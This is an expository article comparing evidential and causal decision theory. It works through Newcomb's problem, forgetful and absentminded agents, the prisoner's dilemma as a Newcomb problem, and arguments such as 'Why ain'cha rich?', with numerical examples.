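# Evidential and Causal Decision Theory in Newcomb-like Problems and Problems of Imperfect Recall

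## Decisions, information and the two theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival theories of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows EDT picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it was about to perform. An agent who follows CDT picks the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not influence. The two theories lead to the same act in most everyday choices, because learning that one will perform an act is usually good news only to the extent that the act has good effects. They can lead to different acts when an act correlates with something that matters to the agent without causing it.

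Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a story about a predictor and two boxes. Economists encountered a related difficulty later, when Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, asked how to model an agent who forgets. They found that interpretations of the standard model that are equivalent for an agent with perfect recall lead to different conclusions for an agent with imperfect recall.

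### Expected utility and dominance

*Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her possible acts are studying and not studying, and the relevant states of the world are passing and failing. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much she values it. Suppose, for illustration, that passing adds 10 to her utility and studying subtracts 2.

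| | She passes | She fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

The student observes that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is also wasted effort. So she should not study. This is an argument from dominance: one act dominates another if it does better whichever state obtains. (A weaker version asks only that it never do worse and sometimes do better.)

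The argument is plainly bad here, since studying changes how likely she is to pass. To take account of that she needs conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), and it measures how likely A is on the supposition that B holds. Say she has a 0.9 chance of passing given that she studies and 0.3 given that she doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

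- Study: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7
- Don't study: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

She should study. Letting the weights vary with the act changed the theory. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount that Leonard Savage's framework attached one probability to each column of such a table, whatever the row. Richard Jeffrey added a second table listing the probability of each state given each act.

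Dominance reasoning is safe only if the states do not depend on the act, but "depend" can mean either that the act is evidence about the state or that it affects the state. Consider a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 0.5 before any toss, and rises to 0.82 if the first toss lands heads. The first toss is evidence about the coin's bias but has no effect on the second toss. Studying, by contrast, is both evidence that the student will pass and a cause of her passing, so we cannot tell from the exam case which relation makes the dominance argument fail. Separating the two requires a case in which the act is evidence about the state but does not affect it.

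### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Nobody changes the contents after that, and the agent knows all of this.

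| | Forecast: only the second box | Forecast: both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many authors make the first box transparent, so that the agent sees the $1,000. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first published the problem, made both boxes opaque, but this difference doesn't affect the problem. To rule out randomizing as a loophole, Nozick also specified that the second box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to choose by some random event.

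Taking both boxes dominates taking only one, because it pays $1,000 more in each column. But people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, while those who take only one almost always leave with $1 million.

Whether either act dominates depends on how one draws the table. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it for the same situation, with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". The two entries for taking both boxes then change places, and neither act dominates. So anyone who relies on dominance needs a reason for dividing up the states one way rather than the other, and there is a different reason for each sense of "depend". If the states have to be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, the original table is illegitimate, because the choice is strong evidence about the forecast, but if it is enough that the acts do not *influence* the states, the table is fine,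 because the forecast is already made. Nozick tried the probabilistic test in his original essay and then gave it up for the causal one.

EDT uses the probabilistic notion and weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. CDT uses the causal notion, so an act can change the weights only through what it would bring about. If the predictor is reliable enough, an agent who follows EDT takes one box and an agent who follows CDT takes two.

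William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the problem. Wolpert and Benford (2010) date it to 1960 and add that Newcomb never published it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, the Princeton professor Martin Kruskal, at what he later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969.

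Martin Gardner introduced Newcomb's problem to a wider public in his July 1973 column in *Scientific American*. The column drew so many letters that Gardner passed them to Nozick, whose reply he printed in March 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four held that such a predictor cannot exist. The split is weak evidence about what people in general would do, since these readers cared enough to write to a magazine, but it shows that neither answer was fringe.

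Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. He also disputes the common complaint that the problem is science fiction. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, which does not require near perfection, and Neal argues that one could set up such a case without any fantastic elements.

A problem is Newcomb-like when the agent's act is evidence about a fact that affects the payoff but that the act does not cause. Some versions have no predictor. In these, the fact might be a medical condition that shares a cause with an attractive habit, or the choice of another person, in a separate room, who thinks just as the agent does.

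### Trees, information sets and memory

A payoff table leaves out the order of events and what the agent knows when it acts. Game theorists represent both with a decision tree. The tree starts from a single point and branches at the agent's decision points and, in some trees, at chance points, where each branch has a fixed probability. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility.

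A patient should take exactly one pill during the day. She has two chances to take it, one in the morning and one in the evening. The outcome is worth 1 to her if she takes exactly one pill and 0 if she takes none or two.

```
morning --- take --- evening --- take : two pills, 0
   |                    |
   |                    +------- skip : one pill,  1
   |
   +------- skip --- evening --- take : one pill,  1
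                        |
                        +------- skip : no pill,   0
```

The evening appears twice in the tree because an evening after a pill and an evening after none are different decision points. Information sets show whether the patient can tell them apart. An information set is a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The agent knows the whole tree and which information set it is in, but not which point in the set it is at. The same acts must be available at every point in the set, since otherwise the agent could work out where it was from its options.

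A policy (game theorists call it a strategy) is a rule fixed in advance that says what to do at each information set. It cannot prescribe different acts at two points in the same set, because the agent could not carry that out. A behaviour strategy is a policy that gives each information set a probability distribution over acts, from which the agent draws afresh at every visit. A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected utility when judged before play begins.

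Now vary the patient's memory and leave everything else alone.

| What she can tell | Information sets | An ex ante optimal policy | Its expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time of day, and whether she has had a pill | Three, with one point each | Take in the morning; in the evening, take only if she hasn't | 1 |
| Time of day only | Morning alone; the two evenings together | Take in the morning, skip in the evening | 1 |
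| Neither | All three points together | Take with probability 1/2 at each visit | 1/2 |

In the top row the patient has perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein state an exact test for this, which goes back to the game theorist Harold Kuhn. An agent has perfect recall if it reaches any two decision points in the same information set through the same sequence of its own information sets and acts. In the middle row the patient fails the test because one evening point follows "morning, take" and the other follows "morning, skip", yet both are in the same information set. She has imperfect recall because she once knew which act she had taken and has lost that information.

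Imperfect recall involves forgetting something one once knew, so it differs from merely lacking information. Suppose the pharmacist may have supplied a dummy pill, and the patient never learns whether this happened. She then has decision points she cannot tell apart because of something she never knew. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this imperfect information and distinguishes it from imperfect recall.

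The bottom row is absentmindedness, a special kind of imperfect recall in which a single course of play passes through the same information set more than once. When the patient sees the packet, she cannot tell whether this is the first time today or the second. No policy without chance can now give her exactly one pill, since "take" gives her two and "skip" gives her none. If she takes a pill with probability p at each visit, she ends up with exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, when p is 1/2.

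This need to randomise arises only with absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce John Isbell's 1957 proof that a single decision maker who is not absentminded can always do at least as well with some deterministic policy as with any randomised one. The patient in the middle row is an example, since she has forgotten something but does not need to randomise.

It also matters when the agent randomizes. Under a mixed strategy, the agent randomizes once, at the start, among deterministic policies. This doesn't help the absentminded patient, whose only deterministic policies are "always take" and "always skip". A patient who knows the time of day could toss a coin at dawn between "morning only" and "evening only" and always take exactly one pill. No behaviour strategy can randomize between these two policies and still guarantee one pill. If she makes a fresh draw each time and takes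 the pill on half of all mornings, she will get the evening wrong half the time, whatever she does then. But to follow the mixed strategy, she would have to remember in the evening how the coin landed, and by assumption she has forgotten. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues use behaviour strategies instead. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise rule out external memory aids, so the patient may not mark the packet.

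Imperfect recall does not require a failing mind. Isbell's decision maker was an organisation whose many agents share one interest and act on instructions at different moments. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise treats a team as a single decision maker with imperfect recall but no absentmindedness. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) add software examples, including a driving assistant that may not store data about the driver and a program running in many places whose copies do not share information.

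### The same gap in both kinds of problem

Go back to the absentminded patient, standing in front of the packet and wondering whether to take a pill. She is in the same position, as far as she can tell, on both occasions. If she concludes that she should take it, that is excellent evidence that she takes it on the other occasion too. But her taking it now does not make her take it then. If this is the evening, the morning is over. If this is the morning, she will have forgotten by the evening. (If she draws lots on each occasion, the results of the two draws are independent of each other. What carries over is the probability she settles on.)

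Her conclusion is also evidence about which point she is at, since always taking the pill rules out "evening, no pill yet" and always skipping it rules out "evening, one pill already".

Under EDT, she supposes that whatever she decides now, she decides at both visits, whereas under CDT she holds her choice at the other visit fixed and considers only what this one pill would do. The agent in Newcomb's problem must likewise either treat the prediction as varying with her choice or hold it fixed. In Newcomb-like problems, the act correlates with a prediction or a hidden trait, while under imperfect recall it correlates with what the agent does, and where it is, at moments it cannot tell apart. For a single forgetful agent, the difference between the theories matters when there is absentmindedness, meaning that one course of play can visit the same information set more than once. The 2023 paper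 by Tewolde and colleagues defines an equilibrium for each theory, roughly a policy that the agent has no reason to depart from partway through, and the two definitions coincide when there is no absentmindedness.

The parallel is imperfect. The forecast in Newcomb's problem has already been made, while the patient's other visit may still be ahead of her. In some decision trees, the present act also determines whether the later visit happens. For example, a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart never reaches the second if he leaves at the first. Part of the dependence is then ordinary causation, which both theories count. The forgetful agent must also judge how likely it is that this is the first visit rather than the second, a question that does not arise in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities, and the answer affects what each theory recommends.

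## How each theory values an act, worked on Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they weight the possible outcomes differently. EDT uses Richard Jeffrey's formula:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the states S, u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P is the agent's credence, meaning her degree of belief. CDT uses this one:

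U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here K ranges over dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The letters V and U come from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), where V measures how welcome the news of an act would be and U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. The weights can vary between acts in V but not in U.

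### The numbers

Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that the predictor is right with probability r whichever act the agent chooses. Then EDT values the acts as follows:

- V(one box) = r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r
- V(both boxes) = r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

Taking one box has the higher value when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005, so a predictor slightly more accurate than a coin flip is enough.

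CDT requires only two dependency hypotheses here, because the second box is either full or empty and nothing the agent does affects which. If it is full, taking it alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking it alone would yield $0 and taking both would yield $1,000. Let q be the agent's credence that the second box is full.

- U(one box) = 1,000,000q
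- U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes wins by 1,000 for every q.

Now let r = 0.9. EDT values taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The two causal values depend on both the predictor's accuracy and the agent's credence p that she will take one box, since q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

| p, her credence that she will take one box | q | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
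| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |

Both of EDT's figures appear in this table, but in different rows. The 101,000 is the causal value of taking both boxes for someone sure that she will take both, and the 900,000 is the causal value of taking one box for someone sure that she will take one. CDT compares only figures in the same row, because the agent has one set of beliefs at a time and her choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

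The theories also need different inputs. Calculating P(S | A) involves dividing by P(A), so V is undefined for an act that the agent is certain she won't perform. CDT can start from q, without any credence about the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference matters to critics such as Isaac Levi, who held that someone who is still deliberating has no degrees of belief about which act she will choose. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that she may have them, though CDT doesn't require them.

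"Accuracy" here must mean accuracy given each act, as Neal defines it. Levi instead took it to mean that the predictor is usually right overall, which isn't enough to produce the conflict. If 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts "both", it is right 99% of the time, but its forecast carries no information about who will do what. V(one box) is then 0 and V(both boxes) is 1,000, so EDT agrees with CDT.

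The predictor's accuracy can also differ between the acts. If the predictor is right about a fraction r₁ of those who take one box and a fraction r₂ of those who take both, EDT recommends taking one box when r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. For example, if the predictor is right about everyone who takes both boxes but only 1% of those who take one, EDT still recommends taking one box, because its expected payoff is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for taking both.

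### Where the formulas part, and when they must agree

In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT differ only in that CDT uses P(S) where EDT uses P(S | A). But CDT doesn't use P(S) for every state, since an act does affect some states. The student from the exam example can divide her credence among three dependency hypotheses.

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Utility if she studies | Utility if she doesn't |
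| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She passes either way | 0.3 | 8 | 10 |
| She passes only if she studies | 0.6 | 8 | 0 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −2 | 0 |

This gives U(study) = 7 and U(don't study) = 3. If her credences in the three hypotheses are the same given either act, V has these values too. CDT holds fixed *how* passing depends on studying and leaves open whether she passes.

Suppose instead that studying has no effect on the result, and that the students who study are mostly the ones who were going to pass anyway. The conditional probabilities of passing can still be 0.9 and 0.3, so V is still 7 for studying and 3 for not studying. But she now has credence only in "passes either way" and "fails either way", and in both cases studying leaves her worse off by 2, so according to CDT she shouldn't study. The two versions of the case have the same conditional probabilities and differ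 only in their causal story, so one can't compute U from the correlations alone.

The general condition for agreement follows from a property of V. It comes out the same however one divides up the possibilities, as long as the utilities and probabilities are right for that division. In particular, we can compute it over dependency hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

This formula always gives the same value as U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K) if P(K | A) = P(K) for every act A and every K, that is, if the act is no evidence about what depends on what. This condition is sufficient for the theories to recommend the same act, but not necessary. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.5003, the choice is weak evidence about what is in the box, but EDT still recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

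U, by contrast, depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The redrawn table for Newcomb's problem has columns for "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". If the agent weights those columns by her unconditional credences, 0.9 and 0.1, she gets 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, the same figures as EDT. This calculation has the same form as U's, but its columns aren't dependency hypotheses, because once the forecast has been made, her act determines whether it is correct. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this fact to locate the disagreement between the theories. It presents both as weighting utilities by the unconditional probability of each state, but requiring different kinds of independence between states and acts. In Newcomb's problem, EDT can therefore use "correct" and "mistaken" as its states (if the predictor is equally accurate for both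 acts), while CDT needs "full" and "empty".

### Four ways to state the causal formula

Robert Stalnaker proposed the oldest version in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper developed it. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, S would obtain":

U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would obtain) × u(A, S)

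Dorst reports that Gibbard and Harper define a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain under one act exactly when it would obtain under the other. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the second box are causally independent of the choice, so "if I took one box, the second box would be full" and "if I took both, the second box would be full" are either both true or both false. Each has probability q, which gives the same values as above.

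This works only if we read the counterfactuals the right way. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* considers someone who took both boxes against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear "if she had taken one box, she would have been rich" as true, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice. They can also hear "if she had taken one box, she would have got nothing" as true, because the forecast would still have been "both". The first reading lets the past vary with the act. The second, which CDT needs, holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence. Someone who uses the first reading in the same formula will take one box, so the counterfactual form doesn't by itself make a theory causal.

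Chance causes a separate problem. Gallow imagines being offered a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. There may be no fact about how the coin would land if one took the bet, in which case "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Both then have probability zero, so the bet gets a value of zero and the formula permits taking it.

Lewis's 1981 version avoids this by using dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies what the *chances* would be if the agent performed each act. Under the hypothesis about the coin, taking the bet would bring an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

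Brian Skyrms wanted to do without unanalysed counterfactuals. He separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those she may influence, C. His formula has two stages, an average over C inside an average over K:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C, K, A) ]

For instance, let K be the student's aptitude, which she can't change tonight, and let C be whether she passes. Suppose she is equally likely to be quick or slow. A quick student passes with probability 0.95 if she studies and 0.5 if she doesn't. For a slow student, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1. Studying is worth 7.5 to a quick student and 6.5 to a slow one, an average of 7. Not studying is worth 5 and 1, an average of 3. The inner calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does. The theories differ at the outer stage. If quick students are more inclined to study, then under EDT her studying is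 evidence that she is quick, which raises the weight on 7.5, while under CDT the weights stay at one half each.

The fourth version uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To find out what an act would bring about, we delete the act's equation, set the act to the chosen value and recompute everything downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(a). It removes the arrows into the act, so only the act's own effects can change, whereas conditioning on the act can also change the probabilities of its causes and of their other effects. In Newcomb's problem the forecast isn't an effect of the act, so intervening on the act doesn't change the forecast's probability.

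Gallow proves that the counterfactual formula and Lewis's give equal values if it is always determinate what each act would lead to and the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree under the weaker assumption that the chances are determinate, as long as the agent has no special information about how chance events will turn out. If even the chances are indeterminate, the versions can give different values. Joyce's example of an indeterminate chance is the chance that one more child, whom you will never actually have, would have grown up to be a dentist. In Newcomb's problem, all the versions recommend taking both boxes.

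### A current formal statement

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the problem as a set of structural equations of this kind. Let A be 0 if the agent takes one box and 1 if she takes both, and let Y be 0 or 1 for the corresponding forecast. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, her payoff is xA + z(1 − Y). EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if an intervention set everyone's act to a. Since A doesn't appear in the equation for Y, an intervention on A adds x and changes nothing else, so CDT takes both boxes. EDT takes one box if

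P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z.

When the accuracy r is the same for both acts, the left side is 2r − 1. With x/z = 0.001, we get r > 0.5005 again.

Sjölander's formulas differ from the older ones mainly in what the probabilities are about. For Lewis, P is one agent's credence about her own situation. Sjölander starts from a population, in which an agent is one particular setting of all the background factors, and E is an average over that population. Each agent acts on a subjective model of the population, which may be wrong. Earlier authors often called their probabilities subjective without saying how they related to the objective ones. Separating the two makes it possible to ask how well a theory would do if its followers had false beliefs.

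Sjölander also adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows, and lets it influence the forecast. He can then ask how much people would earn on average if a policy-maker got them all to follow a given theory. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast "both" if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT earns more on average if Δ < x/z. EDT's condition for taking one box also compares a quantity with x/z, but that quantity is a correlation, while Δ is a causal effect, and the two can differ greatly. A predictor that goes only by age and education might be right 90% of the time in the existing population, but teaching everyone EDT would not change its forecasts. Δ is then 0, and a population of CDT followers earns $1,000 more per person. If the predictor can detect the theory itself, Δ might be 1, in which case EDT followers get $1,000,000 each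 and CDT followers get $1,000.

These averages rank theories for someone who can change the agents before the forecast, whereas V and U rank acts for an agent whose choice has already been forecast. A person can therefore consistently want the whole population to follow EDT when Δ is 1 and, once in front of the boxes, calculate that taking both would yield $1,000 more.

The paper also proposes a new theory, "personal decision theory", on which an agent should maximise her own counterfactual utility rather than the population's average. Sjölander proves that it does at least as well as any rival if the agents' models are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect the agent's theory. Personal decision theory, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes there. Its advantage over CDT comes from reading CDT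 as a rule about population averages, which Lewis's formula doesn't require. A correct model here means that each agent knows exactly what each act would bring her, and an agent using Lewis's formula with that knowledge would put all her credence on the true dependency hypothesis and choose the same act as personal decision theory recommends.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

None of the formulas mentions a predictor. They need only a payoff table and credences, so a quite different story can produce the same decision problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, found one in the best-known example in game theory. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or decline it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* declines. For either of them the payoffs are:

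| | The other declines | The other takes the $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each prisoner does better by taking the money whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both take it than if they both decline. Newcomb's problem has the same payoff table, with the forecast in place of the other prisoner's choice.

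Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing inessential details. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process whose result could have been used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a computer simulation, and it may resemble her poorly. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

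So the earlier calculation applies here too. If a prisoner thinks that the other will choose as she does with probability 0.9, whichever act she chooses, EDT assigns 900,000 to declining and 101,000 to taking the money. CDT holds the other's choice fixed, so it ranks taking the money higher by 1,000. According to Lewis, the theories conflict when the average of her credence that the other will match her if she takes the money and her credence that the other will match her if she declines exceeds (1 + v)/2, where v is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT then recommends declining. With v = 0.001, the threshold is 0.5005. If extra money matters less to her the more she has, so that the million is worth only ten times as much to her as the thousand, v is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.55.

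She can pass the threshold only if her own choice is evidence about the other person's. Believing that most people decline is not enough. Suppose she thinks the other person declines with probability 0.6 whatever she does. Her credence in a match is then 0.6 if she declines and 0.4 if she takes the money, and the average is exactly one half.

Lewis answers people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as fantasy by remarking that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. But the low threshold depends on the lopsided payoffs. In a more ordinary dilemma, mutual cooperation might be worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. If r is the probability that the players' choices match, EDT values cooperating at 3r and defecting at r + 5(1 − r), so it recommends cooperation only if r > 5/7, or about 0.71. Two psychological twins would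 easily meet that threshold, but it is much less clear that two strangers would. If they don't, both theories recommend defection.

Some philosophers reject Lewis's identification. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that it ignores asymmetries in what the agents know in the two cases. Neal thinks the dilemma more closely resembles an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, a simpler case he designed to draw on everyday causal intuitions. In that variant, he recommends the counterpart of taking both boxes. These objections don't affect the arithmetic, but they do affect whether a prisoner could reasonably have the credences that create the conflict, and whether a verdict about one case has to carry over to the other.

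## The arguments for one box and for two

Both sides agree on how to calculate V and U but disagree about which should guide a choice. Most of their arguments are attempts to settle this without assuming the answer.

### Dominance, and a friend who can see into the box

The argument from dominance for taking both boxes runs as follows.

1. The second box is already full or already empty, and the agent's choice has no effect on which.
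2. Taking both boxes dominates taking one.
3. When one act dominates another, and the choice has no effect on the state, the dominant act is the rational one.
4. So the agent should take both boxes.

A defender of EDT accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3, because the choice is still *evidence* about the state. Taking both boxes is better whether the second box is full or empty. Yet if the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers do far better on average, because nine in ten of them have a full box, compared with one in ten two-boxers.

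Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have a lower death rate than its rival for both mild and serious cases, yet a higher death rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are serious cases. The comparison doesn't obviously help the evidentialist, since a sick person should go to the better hospital whatever its overall record. She has to answer that picking a hospital normally gives a patient no evidence about how ill he is, whereas picking boxes gives the agent strong evidence about what is in them.

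Another argument appeals to better information. In it, the back of the second box is glass, and a friend of the agent stands behind it.

1. The friend can see what is in the box and wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible.
2. If he sees the million, he hopes that she takes both boxes. If he sees nothing, he hopes so too.
3. The agent knows this without hearing a word from him.
4. An agent should do what she knows a better-informed friend would want her to do.
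5. So she should take both boxes.

The evidentialist replies that the friend has this hope only because he has looked. Once an agent has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, and EDT itself recommends taking both boxes. For an agent who hasn't looked, the choice is still evidence, and agents who follow their friends' silent wishes mostly leave with $1,000. This reply is consistent, but it commits the evidentialist to taking one box even though she knows she would prefer to take both if she learned what was in the box, whatever she learned.

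### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers point to the results. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Their version has roughly these steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse, which a rational agent would not choose.

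Lewis gave the standard causal reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since "rewards" would suggest that the choice causes the money to be there.

Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept this excuse in principle, but he concluded that he couldn't. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who will make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that choice is taking both boxes. Then taking both is a nearly sure sign of the million, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the choice is taking one box leads to the same contradiction. No predictor can openly follow such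 a policy, so an evidentialist never expects, when she chooses, the act she thinks irrational to come with the riches. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Ahmed and Price reply that it doesn't matter why one-boxers do better. They argue that if everyone knows the strategy CDT condemns will earn more on average, it is rational to follow that strategy. But Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that the expected return on an act is its evidential value V, so saying that a rational agent maximises expected return assumes EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that one-boxers are richer *because* they choose rationally.

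Wells then offers a case where that kind of inference fails. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the second box for people with blue eyes and nothing for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each month for no reason. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan that looks for some neural property common among one-boxers, Wells says, then one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the property, just as Blue is rich because of his eyes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread, so the quality of their meals is no evidence for either theory.

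An evidentialist can reply that the cases differ. Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice is no evidence about it, and under EDT he should take both boxes. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is her best evidence of whether she does. So the eye-colour case shows that being richer isn't always a sign of having chosen well, but it leaves open whether being richer is such a sign in Newcomb's problem.

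Some causal theorists want to keep a link between rationality and wealth. The two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* concludes that the mark of rational choice is the wealth an agent *creates* in the long run, rather than the wealth she ends up with.

### Cases meant to leave evidentialists poorer

Causal theorists could use the same taunt against EDT if there were a fair test in which its followers ended up poorer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one about baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game the agent must bet either on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins $2 rather than $1 if she is going to win and loses $1 rather than $2 if she is going to lose. It therefore loses 70 cents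 a game on average. According to Arntzenius, CDT bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox do better, and the same holds among people who hear that they will lose. Backing the Yankees looks better only if one combines the two groups. The evidentialist insists here on comparing bettors within each group, a kind of comparison she rejects in Newcomb's problem. She justifies this by saying that the bettor knows which group she belongs to.

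Wells's own case tries to guarantee equal opportunities with a coin. If the coin lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, the box contains a bill for $4,000. The agent has to accept the box, but she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. (Paying gets her nothing extra.) A predictor forecasts whether she will pay and then sets a light:

| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she pays |
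| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

She can look at the light before she decides, or spend $2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values of her options, leaving out that fee, are:

| What she knows | V(pay $3,000) | V(take it for free) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
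| The light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −2,000 | 1,000 |

In the first row, if the light is on and she pays, the predictor foresaw that she would. The table for the light then leaves only the cheque, so she is sure to gain $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3. Paying is also the better news when the light is off, because it leaves a 1/3 chance of a cheque, whereas the bill is certain if she takes the box for free.

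So a follower of EDT who looks will pay the $3,000 whatever she sees. She can work out beforehand that looking has an expected loss of $2,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which has an expected loss of only $1,000. A follower of CDT looks and takes the box for free, since this leaves her $3,000 better off than paying would, whatever is in the box. She gains $1,000 on average, while the follower of EDT loses $1,000 on average, even though a fair coin filled the box for both of them.

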